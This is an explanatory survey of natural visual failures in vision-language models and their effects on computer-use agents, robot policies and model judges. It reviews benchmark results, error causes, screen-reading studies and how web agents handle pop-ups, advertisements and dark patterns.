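# How visual failures of vision-language models affect computer-use agents, robots and image judges

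## What is a natural visual failure, and how does it reach an action?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers first offered VLMs for describing photographs and answering questions about them, but the same models now also operate computers from screenshots, steer robots from camera images, and grade pictures or finished tasks that other models produced. They misread some images that any adult reads at a glance, even when nobody has tampered with them. In a conversation, such an error produces a wrong sentence, which the reader may notice. In a system that acts, it can produce a wrong click, a wrong arm movement, or a verdict that a failed task succeeded.

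### From pixels to text

A typical VLM has three parts. The visual encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A projection then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted vectors, called visual tokens, before the question and writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

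Many open models took their encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing or how wide the gap between two lines is, so this training does little to make the encoder preserve such details. In the usual design, the encoder processes the image without access to the question. The visual tokens then come before the question in the language model, where each token can draw only on earlier ones. The question therefore can't change what the visual tokens contain, only what the model retrieves from them.

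### Natural failures and attacks

A natural visual failure is a model's misreading of an image, screen or scene that nobody designed to fool it. In an attack, someone alters pixels or plants text to push the model toward a particular error. *NaturalBench* (2024) makes the same distinction. It tests models on unaltered, ordinary photographs, whereas earlier researchers had perturbed images or prompts to break models.

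A natural visual failure differs from an attack in that nobody set out to mislead the model. Dark patterns, interface designs that lead people into choices they did not intend, can cause natural failures. A designer who puts a bright "accept" button next to a faint grey "decline" link means to mislead human visitors. For a web agent, this design is part of the ordinary environment, as glare is for a robot, so an agent that overlooks the grey link has failed naturally. Instructions hidden in the page for AI agents to obey would be an attack.

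Some natural failures are random slips that disappear on a second try. Others, called blind spots, recur whenever a certain kind of content appears.

### Blind spots from 2024 to 2026

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for blind spots in the encoder itself. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and collected pairs of photographs that CLIP encoded almost identically but DINOv2 encoded very differently. For 150 of these pairs, they wrote questions about the visible difference, such as "Is the dog facing left or right?" People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that, and GPT-4V still scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

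*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) used plain geometry instead. The seven tasks in its BlindTest benchmark include judging whether two circles overlap, counting how often two lines cross, and naming which letter in a word has a red oval around it. Four leading models averaged 58.07% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 77.84%. The models could read the word and recognise the oval, but they struggled to name the letter when the oval was drawn over the word. With much more space between the shapes, some models came close to 100%.

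Models also made mistakes on photographs of everyday scenes. *NaturalBench* pairs two similar photographs with two questions. Each question has a different answer for each photograph, so a model that ignores the picture fails. People answered all four combinations correctly in 92.1% of cases, GPT-4o in 39.6%, and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in 55.1%.

Frontier models have since closed part of the gap. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent systems on 55 benchmarks, including BlindTest, and reported scores by capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched the human reference on spatial relations in flat images (96.0 against 95.8) and on reading text (98.1 against 98.0). It was still behind on counting (82.7 against 94.0) and further behind on visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9). The computer-vision company Roboflow includes some newer models in its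 leaderboard, *Vision Evals* (2026). In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 89.4% over the leaderboard's five tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 86.5%.

Models score much lower on tests that concentrate on their remaining weaknesses. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that three annotators had all answered correctly, then removed those that current models had mastered. GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested on the remaining 2,876 questions, solving 65.6% within three tries, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Because of this selection, the figures don't measure how often Astra misreads an average image, but they do show that there are still many easy questions it cannot answer.

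*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on puzzles about tangled loops, connected regions and crossing lines. Three people solved nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 with the image and 2 of 85 without it, and no model solved any of the five items on ordering line intersections.

Crowding explains some of the difference between these results. In *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and a Claude model counted the crossings in knot diagrams almost perfectly when there were 8 and did no better than chance when there were 20. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many dots a model can count before its accuracy drops below about 80%. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini and about 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Visual failures thus depend on both the model and how crowded the image is, so a model that handles a sparse screen well may still fail on a dense one.

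### Evidence lost and evidence unused

A wrong answer alone is not enough to tell whether the encoder failed to record the information or the language model failed to use information the encoder had recorded.

Tong and colleagues argued for the first cause. Across their nine categories of visual detail, they found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models built on CLIP-type encoders, did badly where CLIP did badly, with a correlation above 0.7. Larger CLIP models improved on only two of the nine categories, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". If an encoder turns two different pictures into nearly the same vectors, the language model has little information to tell them apart.

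The evidence for the second cause comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed the encoders of two small open models and recovered the answers to the two-circle and line-crossing tasks with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had captured the geometry that the full models failed to express in their answers. But a probe trained for one narrow task may pick up information in a form that the language model never learned to use, so the result shows that the information was present but not how usable it was.

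In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how actual errors divide between the two causes. They used 6,074 photographs in which annotators had marked objects and recorded their attributes. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to choose an object's colour, material or shape from a fixed list, such as a list of 11 colours.

For each wrong answer the researchers needed to know whether the visual tokens covering the object had supported the right one. Their method, VELens, works as follows:

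1. It takes the vector of each visual token at every layer of the language model and passes it through the model's own output stage, which normally selects the next word. This yields a ranking of the whole vocabulary for that patch of the image.
2. It computes the share of competing words that the correct word outranks. On a patch showing a red traffic light, "red" should stand above "green" and "yellow".
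3. It pools these scores over the object's patches, which gives one number per layer, and a simple classifier trained on annotated examples turns the numbers into a yes or no.
4. A second probe checks that the model has located the object at all. The most accurate version of this probe measured how strongly the object's name in the question draws on the object's patches.

An error counts as unused evidence only when both probes are positive. By this rule, unused evidence accounts for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The combined probe scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

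Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower limit. They added noise to the object in the image, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and ran the probe again. If $\mu$ is the true share of errors with unused evidence, then

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe negative} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{probe negative after noise} \mid \text{error})}.$$

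When evidence is truly absent, the probe should be negative at least as often as when noise merely weakens the evidence. For LLaVA, the probe was negative on 15.6% of errors, and the published limit implies that it would be negative about 69% of the time after noise. Truly absent evidence can then explain at most 15.6/69, or roughly 22.5%, of LLaVA's errors. The remaining errors, at least 77.5%, are cases of unused evidence. The same calculation gives at least 61.0% for Qwen.

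The researchers tested the diagnosis by forcing the language model to attend more strongly to the object's patches. The results support it: this corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. However, about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained. The method also requires knowing in advance where the object is, so it is not yet a practical fix.

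These percentages may not hold for other models or questions. Both models are small and well behind the frontier, and the lower limits assume that noise is a fair stand-in for missing evidence. The choice of colour questions probably matters more. Colour was one of the two categories in which Tong and colleagues saw larger encoders improve, so one would expect the evidence to survive there. The percentages could be quite different for questions about orientation or counting.

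If the encoder lost the evidence, the system needs a better encoder or a closer picture, because asking the same model again about the same image will not restore it. A change of procedure may help when the evidence is there but the model did not use it. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra counted better with tools, when it first pointed to each object and then counted the points. Some robot control policies also encode a target but do not use it.

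### Where a misreading enters an agent, a robot and a judge

A computer-use agent is a model that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. It receives a screenshot and a goal, writes the next action, and gets a new screenshot after a program carries out that action. The model can misread the state of the screen, for instance by taking an unticked box for a ticked one. It can also fail at GUI grounding, the step of finding the screen position of the element that an instruction refers to. For example, it may know which button to click but click beside it. Finally, it can misread the next screenshot when checking whether the action worked, and this error conceals the earlier ones. Some agents also read the page structure, the machine-readable description of the interface, and so depend less on the screenshot.

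Robots come in two broad designs. In one, a VLM names the object to fetch or lists the next steps in words, and a separate controller moves the robot. A person or a second program can check those words before the robot acts. The other design uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy, usually built on a VLM, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. If the VLA misreads a position or confuses two cups, the error directly affects how the arm moves, often with no text to check beforehand, and some of the results cannot be undone.

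A judge is a model that scores or compares outputs, or decides whether a task was completed. It takes no actions itself, and it may look at an image only once. If it misreads the image, its verdict can be wrong. The most harmful error is often a false positive, in which the judge accepts a wrong output or a failed task as correct. Other systems rely on the verdict, so an agent stops working, a benchmark records a success, or a training process rewards the behaviour that led to the failure. Using a judge to check an agent helps only with errors that the judge does not also make, and different models sometimes give the same wrong answer.

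### From one question to fifty steps

An agent or a robot reads a new image at every step, and a single uncorrected misreading may spoil the whole task. Accuracy of 99%, which looks excellent on a question-answering test, may therefore be too low for a long task. If the chance of an uncorrected misreading is $p$ at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps go right is $(1-p)^n$. Over 50 steps, this is about 95% when $p$ is 0.1%, 60% when $p$ is 1%, and 8% when $p$ is 5%.

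This illustration is not a forecast, because real systems differ from it in two ways. First, they can recover from errors. If the model misreads 1% of screens but notices and undoes half of those errors in time, the uncorrected rate is 0.5%, and the chance of a clean run rises to 78%. The model has a chance to catch its errors because it receives a new image after every action. Rasheed and colleagues describe a simulated household episode in which GPT-6 Astra had only the view from the robot's camera. It ran into obstacles, backed up, went around them and reached the pillow it was looking for. None of the other five systems solved that episode.

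The second departure from independence is that errors can repeat. If errors were independent, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and may start over twice would finish about 94% of its tasks. This calculation fails when a model has blind spots, because it makes the same errors on each attempt. For example, a model that misreads every screen in one task out of a hundred, and no screen in the rest, still has an average error of 1% per step. It completes 99% of tasks, but starting over does not help with the remaining 1%. Real systems presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. On the questions that Su and colleagues collected, GPT-6 Astra answered more than a third wrong three times in a row, which suggests that a good share of errors on hard material repeat. Calculating the rate of completed tasks from average accuracy therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

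## How do computer-use agents misread screens?

A computer-use agent can fail a task because it misreads the screen, clicks in the wrong place or plans poorly. Each problem needs a different fix, so researchers have tried to tell them apart by examining the agent's individual steps.

### One step, from screenshot to screenshot

Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, express the agent's cycle of screenshot and action as a formula. At step $t$, the model $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ from the user's instruction $I$, a record $H_{t-1}$ of earlier steps and the current screenshot $o_t$:

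$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, H_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The action usually contains a sentence of intent, such as "click the Back button", and a mouse or keyboard event, such as a left click at pixel (10, 20). Only the event affects the computer and therefore the next screenshot, $o_{t+1}$. Screenshots take up much of the model's input, so the record keeps every past action but only the last few images. If the agent misread an older screen, it can only go back to what it wrote at the time.

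Suppose a user asks an agent to switch off the 7:00 alarm on a phone. The agent may overlook the switch beside that alarm (a missed element) or read 7:00 as 1:00 (misread text). It may also take the switch to be off already and stop without doing anything (a misread state). Misreading whether a button is enabled, a row is selected or a menu is expanded is the same kind of error. Or the agent may read everything correctly but tap a few pixels too low and switch off the alarm below, which is a failure of GUI grounding. Deleting the alarm instead of switching it off is a planning error, which better vision would not prevent.

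An agent that misses an element may still scroll or search for it. A misread state is probably harder to recover from, because the agent has no reason to look again.

### How often each error occurs

In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) counted errors in runs by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They labelled a screen as misread when the agent was wrong about anything visible, such as which object was selected or whether a dialog was open. They recorded a grounding error only if the agent had named the right target but its click missed. Planning errors included misunderstanding the goal and stopping too early. Another label covered errors involving operations that the screen does not show, such as a command inside a closed menu. In one run, the agent needed to create a folder but pressed a keyboard shortcut that only showed or hid the bookmarks bar.

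On OSWorld, a set of everyday tasks on a Linux desktop, the agent completed 18.3% of 316 tasks. Planning errors appeared in 82.6% of the labelled runs, misread screens in 73.1%, hidden operations in 67.1% and missed clicks in 27.5%. A typical run received two or three labels, so the percentages don't show which error made it fail. Another model assigned the labels, and some may be wrong.

The mix of errors changed with the interface. On 50 web tasks from the WebForge benchmark, missed clicks appeared in 70.0% of labelled runs, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the many small targets on web pages. On AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screenshots, misread screens were the most common error at 45.1%.

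The researchers then gave the agent examples from earlier runs, cropped to the part of the screen where an action had taken effect, along with examples of recovering from mistakes. Misread screens fell from 73.1% to 32.3% on OSWorld, but success rose only from 18.3% to 27.2%. Planning errors still appeared in 67.1% of labelled runs. Removing more than half of this weak model's misreadings led it to complete relatively few additional tasks. Whole-screenshot examples helped less and made clicking worse, with missed clicks rising to 36.1%.

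### Clicks that miss

A model outputs a click position as a pair of numbers, so it must locate an icon precisely as well as recognise it. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, an icon 20 pixels across takes up about 1% of the width. The benchmark ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well models locate such targets in high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scores 92.7% without tools, against 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's error rate is about a third of Sol's.

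Some developers add a critic, a model that reviews each proposed action before the agent carries it out. Earlier critics relied mainly on the agent's stated intent, which can be correct even when the position it chooses is wrong. Lee and colleagues instead mark the proposed position on the screenshot, and their critic identifies the element under the mark before judging the action. Across web, phone and desktop benchmarks, the critic raised the average success rate from 41.4% to 50.4% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 31.0% to 38.3% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The critic also keeps a running summary of what the agent has achieved, so the position check accounts for only part of the gain.

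A missed click does the most damage when the agent then misjudges the next screenshot. Choi and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It opened the correct dialog but missed the Play button, then assumed the task was complete.

### The same tasks from text and from screenshots

In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) directly measured how many tasks would have succeeded with a correct reading of the screen, which labels assigned after a failure can't establish. They split an agent into two models. The reader (Qwen3-VL-4B) turns each screenshot into a list of elements with their text, state and position. The policy (Qwen3-8B) chooses actions from that list and never sees the image.

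The test platform, MobileGym, simulates Chinese-language phone apps and can also generate a correct list of what is visible on the screen, with no hidden page structure. The same policy can therefore attempt the same task using either this "text view" or the reader's version of the screen. After practising in text, the policy completed 87.5% of new instances of its tasks from the text view and 43.0% from screenshots.

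Most of the reader's errors were omissions. On 1,007 screenshots containing 38,579 elements, it missed 8,514 elements and misread the text of 1,297 and the state of 74. About 17% of the elements it listed matched nothing on the screen. The low count for states is consistent with Choi and colleagues' findings. Xu and Wang counted only the settings of controls such as switches and tick boxes, presumably a small share of all elements, whereas Choi and colleagues' label also covers beliefs about dialogs, selections and progress.

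Part of the gap came from the order of the list. The policy was trained on elements listed row by row, but the reader often listed them in another order, such as column by column. In a simulation, listing the correct elements in the reader's order lowered success by 21.8 percentage points, while listing misread elements in the correct order lowered it by 47.0 points.

#### Errors that return

If the reader misread an element in one attempt, it misread the same element in another attempt 73.2% of the time, compared with 30.9% expected from independent errors at the same rate. When it got the same text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text in 98.9% of cases. A larger Qwen reader also repeated errors more often than expected (77.7% against 24.9%). The margin was much smaller for InternVL3-8B, from another model family (89.7% against 77.6%), because it misread most elements anyway.

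Because of these blind spots, the policy does some tasks easily and rarely succeeds at others. It always opened WeChat's list of blocked contacts, whether it worked from the text view or from screenshots. It also always found a book's rating from the text view, but it succeeded in only 12.5% of attempts from screenshots.

Because of the same pattern, adding random errors during training did not help. Xu and Wang inserted these errors into the text view at the reader's measured rates, to train the policy to handle them. The policy reached 52.0% success on screenshots, no measurable improvement on the 55.6% from training directly on the reader's output. Random errors fall on different elements in each attempt, so they do not prepare a policy for a button that is missing every time.

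#### Training the reader instead of the policy

Xu and Wang then used their budget of about 2,000 screenshots to train the reader, leaving the policy unchanged. In this training, which they call reader alignment, the reader learns to reproduce the content and order of the correct list for each screenshot. Success rose to 80.9%, compared with 55.6% when a similar budget was used on the policy. Two repeats with different random seeds gave 76.3% and 73.9%, so 80.9% is the best of three results, but all three are well above 55.6%.

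The policy reached 67.2% when given the same labelled screenshots so that it could adapt to the faulty lists. One likely reason for the shortfall is that a policy cannot click an element missing from its list.

Alignment cut the share of misread elements from 25.6% to 1.6%, and from 27.0% to 2.9% on screens whose content was absent from the training set. Xu and Wang trained only the language part of the screen-reading model and left the visual encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have captured enough to identify most of the elements that were misread before alignment. This fits Veikherman and colleagues' finding that models often fail to use visual evidence they have encoded. However, the model may also have learned what these apps usually display.

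An agent can complete fewer tasks even when its screen reader misreads fewer elements. Xu and Wang trained another reader on lists from which they had deleted a random quarter of the elements. It misread 12.3% of elements, about half the original reader's rate, but the policy completed only 22.1% of tasks with it, about half as many as with the original. This may be because the new reader missed more of the elements that the policy needed. In an exploratory count, it missed 22.5% of them, while the original missed only 6.4%, despite missing 22.1% of all elements. Accuracy averaged over the whole screen can therefore be a poor guide to an agent's success.

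#### How far the result extends

The 44-point gap was measured with a small reader that the researchers chose partly because it misread a lot. They wanted a reader that would lower a scripted program's success by at least 15 points. After they had revised the scoring, a model twice the size, reading full-size screenshots, lowered it by only 13.9 points. The gap did not depend entirely on the choice of reader, since the trained policy reached only 48.9% with the larger one.

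All the task results come from one simulated platform, MobileGym, and from kinds of task that the policy had practised. MobileGym also displays a repeated screen identically each time. In the test, 36.9% of screens exactly matched one from the training set, and a simple lookup of stored screens recovered 70% of the gain from alignment. A real phone would show fewer exact repeats.

On apps left out of its training, the new reader misread 7.6% of elements, compared with 26.3% for the original reader. But task success was 70.4% with the new reader and 73.6% with the original. The test covered only nine kinds of task, and the margin of error for the difference in success ran from a loss of 25 points to a gain of 15, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit.

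Xu and Wang also tested the reader on recorded screenshots from real Android apps, without running tasks. Its errors recurred in 58.3% of cases, against an expected 34.8%. Alignment on 2,000 screenshots helped far less here. It cut the share of misread elements from 36.7% to 27.5%, with no reduction on apps it had not covered.

### When the reading is almost perfect

Even with the aligned reader, 133 attempts failed. In 67 of them, the first discrepancy was in the reader's list. In the other 66, the policy did not act on any misread element, and it also failed the same task from the text view. As perception improves, a growing share of failures must have causes other than misreading.

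In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced such causes in an agent that plays Pac-Man. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to transcribe the game screen into a grid of symbols for walls, pellets, ghosts and the player. The model transcribed each of 24 screenshots three times and got 37,797 of 37,800 cells right. The three errors fell in different transcriptions, so 69 of the 72 transcriptions were entirely correct.

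In a separate test on 531 screenshots, the model transcribed 80.4% of whole maps without error. The two results are compatible because a map of this size has 525 cells, and 99.96% accuracy per cell would leave a mistake in about one map in five if errors were independent.

One such mistake had lasting effects in an early version of the agent. The model placed Pac-Man one cell too far to the right, where there was a wall. The program that maintained the agent's map treated any cell containing Pac-Man as open floor, so it erased the wall. The next reading was correct, but the wall stayed missing from the map the agent used to plan routes. Wang and colleagues later prevented characters' positions from changing the stored walls. They describe only this case, which doesn't show how often such errors persist.

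The agent also often did not know which way the ghosts were heading, which its safety check needed to judge moves. A later version lost four games in which it had the right positions for Pac-Man and the pellets at all 431 recorded moments. It was missing at least one ghost's heading at 291 of those moments, and the safety check rejected every move it tested at 292. When the researchers supplied the true headings, that number fell to 92. They did not test whether this would have won more games.

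A single frame does not show a ghost's heading, because the ghosts' eyes in this version of the game point towards Pac-Man. Two successive frames do contain clues, but the model made little use of them. In a small test, it answered "up" in all 21 cases where it gave a heading that could be scored, and was right twice. Comparing the ghosts' positions in the two frames gave 23 correct headings out of 27. The missing headings were therefore partly a visual failure, which a test of single screenshots would not detect.

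The rules for acting mattered as well. In one experiment, a program with access to the exact game state proposed routes and the model chose among them. Better rules for accepting and following routes raised the number of games won from 40 to 62 out of 64, with no change to the model.

In another comparison on the same kind of map, the agent won 60 of 64 games with the exact game state, and 55 with screenshots plus feedback about its own moves and the pellets it had eaten. Relying on screenshots hurt this agent's performance far less than it hurt that of Xu and Wang's policy. But the model had trained on the game's own graphics and played on one familiar map, so it resembles the aligned reader more than it resembles a general agent opening unfamiliar software.

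### Where frontier agents stand

Frontier agents complete far more tasks than the small models in these experiments. The standard test is OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision of OSWorld. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) compiled the scores developers had published by June 2026: 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

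OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. It has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and the final state of each must pass about 27 checkpoints on average. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that an agent passes, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it passes all of them. The web-automation company Steel.dev collects both on its leaderboard:

| System | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
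|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI's run, on the tasks that need no internet |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | Run by the benchmark's authors |

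The leaderboard has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the conditions differ, small gaps between rows mean little.

Failures on this benchmark cluster by task. Muse Spark 1.3 passed all 27 checkpoints in 32% of tasks, which would almost never happen if it passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 66.9%. Blind spots could cause this clustering, but so could any early error that makes later checkpoints unreachable.

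Neither benchmark tests vision alone. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task in the original OSWorld after its 2025 revision. An agent could complete about 15% of the tasks with only a terminal, where it types commands and reads text. For another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with typed commands and Python scripts. One task is to fill each blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent has to find out which file is open, but it can then fill the cells with a short script instead of reading them from the screen. The benchmark gives full credit for this, and agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than those limited to the graphical interface.

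Other features of the tasks affect the scores. Epoch AI found serious errors, such as wrong reference answers, in about 10% of the tasks. Roughly another 10% depend on live websites that may change. Many instructions are ambiguous. An agent asked to align a text box to the right may see the slide perfectly and still move the box when it should have aligned the text inside it.

A high score therefore leaves room for much misreading. Suppose an agent completes all of the 45% of tasks that need little use of the graphical interface. It then needs to complete only about 73% of the remaining tasks to score 85% overall. This example is hypothetical, because no one has published such a split for these models, and Epoch AI's percentages do not apply to OSWorld 2.0. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, errors on ScreenSpot-Pro fell by about two thirds, but OpenAI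 reports that the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. Better clicking alone evidently does not fix most of the remaining failures in tasks this long.

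## What do pop-ups, cookie banners, advertisements and dark patterns do to web agents?

Most benchmarks for computer-use agents leave out the interruptions common in ordinary browsing. A cookie banner may cover the button an agent needs, or an advertisement may look just like that button. An agent can fail because it misreads such a page. It can also read every word correctly and still make a mistake, such as buying insurance that the site had selected by default.

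### Plain interruptions

Yang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Robust*, recorded volunteers using websites and Windows programs, and found seven common kinds of interruption:

- a click that has no effect
- an unexpected login page
- a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out
- an advertising pop-up
- a cookie-consent pop-up
- a page that keeps loading
- a lost network connection

An agent has to recognize which kind of interruption it faces, because it should close an advertisement, wait for a slow page and hand a CAPTCHA to a person. Of the 5,318 tasks in the dataset, 200 contain an interruption, and all five models in the experiments did substantially worse on those 200.

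This test uses recorded screenshots, so the agent sees the correct next screen even after a wrong click. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore interrupted agents during 152 live tasks in eight Android apps. A program checks the text on the screen to choose a fitting moment for an interruption. For example, it asks for location access when the agent opens the driving page of a map. Refusing closes the app, while accepting switches the phone to its settings, and the agent has to find its way back. Other interruptions include low-battery warnings, lost Wi-Fi, crashes and update prompts.

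The success rates of two agents built to operate interfaces, UI-TARS-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B, fell by up to 33%. That drop does not measure vision alone, because an agent may read the permission request correctly and then lose track of its task in the settings. The test also covers phone apps, so it provides little evidence of how often websites cause such trouble.

### Dark patterns on live websites

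A dark pattern steers the agent toward a particular wrong choice. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that works. It built on earlier research, including a study by Ma and colleagues, first released in 2024, which found that crowded screens can distract models from what the user wants.

SusBench consists of 313 tasks on 55 live websites, such as ordering a pizza or booking a bus. A browser extension inserts a dark pattern into the real page as it loads, so every agent sees the same design on a working site. Guo and colleagues also gave 29 people 10 to 20 of the tasks each, telling them it was a simulated shopping experiment. Afterwards, 25 of them said they thought the designs came from the websites themselves.

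People avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the five agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no detectable overall difference. The type of pattern mattered far more. These are the rates for people and agents combined:

| Dark pattern | Example of a failure | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | Clicking the prominent button for a paid offer instead of the plain "No thanks" | 99% |
| Fake social proof | Accepting an offer because of invented claims about other customers | 93% |
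| Confirm shaming | Accepting an offer whose refusal is worded to cause guilt | 90% |
| Forced action | Downloading an app although a faint link allows continuing on the web | 89% |
| Pop-up ad | Clicking the advertisement instead of closing it | 84% |
| Disguised ad | Clicking an advertisement that looks like one of the page's own buttons | 65% |
| Trick wording | Choosing "I do not want no notification" | 45% |
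| Preselection | Leaving a paid extra selected | 29% |
| Hidden information | Never opening the text that conceals a fee | 11% |

The scoring helps explain the lowest figures. For hidden information, anyone who never clicks a line such as "See extra fee of the product" is counted as failing, whether or not the fee would have changed their decision. The 11% therefore reflects how rarely people and agents look further, and it probably overstates how often the design harmed them. Preselection can also be ambiguous. One sample task tells the agent to order a pizza and keep all other options at their defaults, so an agent that leaves a preselected paid extra in the order is arguably following instructions.

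### What page structure adds and what it leaves out

In SusBench, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents worked from screenshots alone. The other three agents ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, open-source software that also reads the page structure. Browser Use draws boxes on the screenshot around the elements it has found and lists those elements for the model.

Both screenshot-only agents avoided 65.5% of pop-up ads, while the Browser Use agents avoided between 93.1% and 100%. For example, the pop-up inserted into the website of the delivery company UPS had a close button that was hard to see in the screenshot, but Browser Use drew a box around it because it was an ordinary element in the page's code. People couldn't see the code either, but they avoided 86.2% of the pop-up ads, and several said they closed such pop-ups by reflex.

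The order reversed for disguised ads. The screenshot-only agents avoided 83.9% of them, compared with 69.0% for GPT-5 in Browser Use, 46.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Starbucks site, a fake checkout button appeared below the word "Advertisement" in small type. Browser Use drew its box around the button but not the word, which may have led the model to treat the button as real. The word was presumably still legible in the screenshot, so the model seems to have received it but not used it.

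Claude Sonnet 4's main weakness changed with its view of the page and the software around it. From screenshots alone, it avoided 65.5% of pop-ups and 83.9% of disguised ads. In Browser Use, it avoided 93.1% of pop-ups but only 46.7% of disguised ads.

These figures are uncertain because each is based on only about 30 tasks. Guo and colleagues made 135 comparisons between pairs of agents, or between agents and people, on single patterns, and none was statistically significant after correction. The overall profiles across the nine patterns did differ significantly. The screenshots the researchers inspected fit their explanation, but an experiment that changed only the agent's input would test it better.

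#### Advertisements in code and in pictures

Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025), in *Machine-Readable Ads*, copied the website of an Austrian newspaper and asked agents to subscribe. The page had advertisements for the subscription on both sides. When these were plain linked pictures, no agent clicked them, even with the words "Order Now" painted into the image. When they laid a real button over the same picture, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both in Browser Use, clicked an advertisement in 7 of 10 runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 5 of 10. Clicks rose to 9 or 10 in 10 runs when the page's code contained a description that was invisible on the screen.

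Whether these agents treat something as a button therefore depends heavily on the code. Operator, OpenAI's screenshot-based agent, always used the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page instead. That link was all it needed, so this doesn't show that it overlooked the advertisements.

*Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) tested agents on a mock hotel-booking site, with 100 runs per model. GPT-4o clicked the banner 59 times when its text was part of the page, but only 18 times when the text was part of an image. The same change raised its clicks on a separate sponsored listing from 12 to 44, so it mostly booked a different hotel. Claude's banner clicks also fell, from 59 to 27, but Gemini's rose from 29 to 47. The advertisements had little influence when the user stated a clear criterion. When asked for something cheap, the agents chose the cheapest hotel in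 90% to 100% of runs.

Both kinds of agent can miss information in moving advertisements because they see the page only when they take a screenshot. Nitu and colleagues showed a discount code for two seconds of a 12-second video. Among the Browser Use agents, only GPT-4o caught it, by luck, in one of ten runs. Operator failed in every run because no single frame showed both the shop's name and the code. But when the advertisement was a rotating set of pictures, Operator used the controls to reach the right one in every run.

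### Failures without a misreading

Agents fail visually when they overlook a close button or mistake an advertisement for a button. The dark patterns that work best in SusBench mostly don't depend on such failures. A ticked box, for example, is easy to see, and the reasons agents give for their actions suggest that they often do see it.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on one task for each of 16 dark patterns and examined their reasoning. In one task, a box allowing data sharing was already ticked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned the box and left it alone, one of them explaining that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". In another, the site slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Claude noticed the duplicate but went to the checkout anyway, whereas 70% of people working alone avoided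 this trap. The agents seem to have treated anything outside the literal task as irrelevant.

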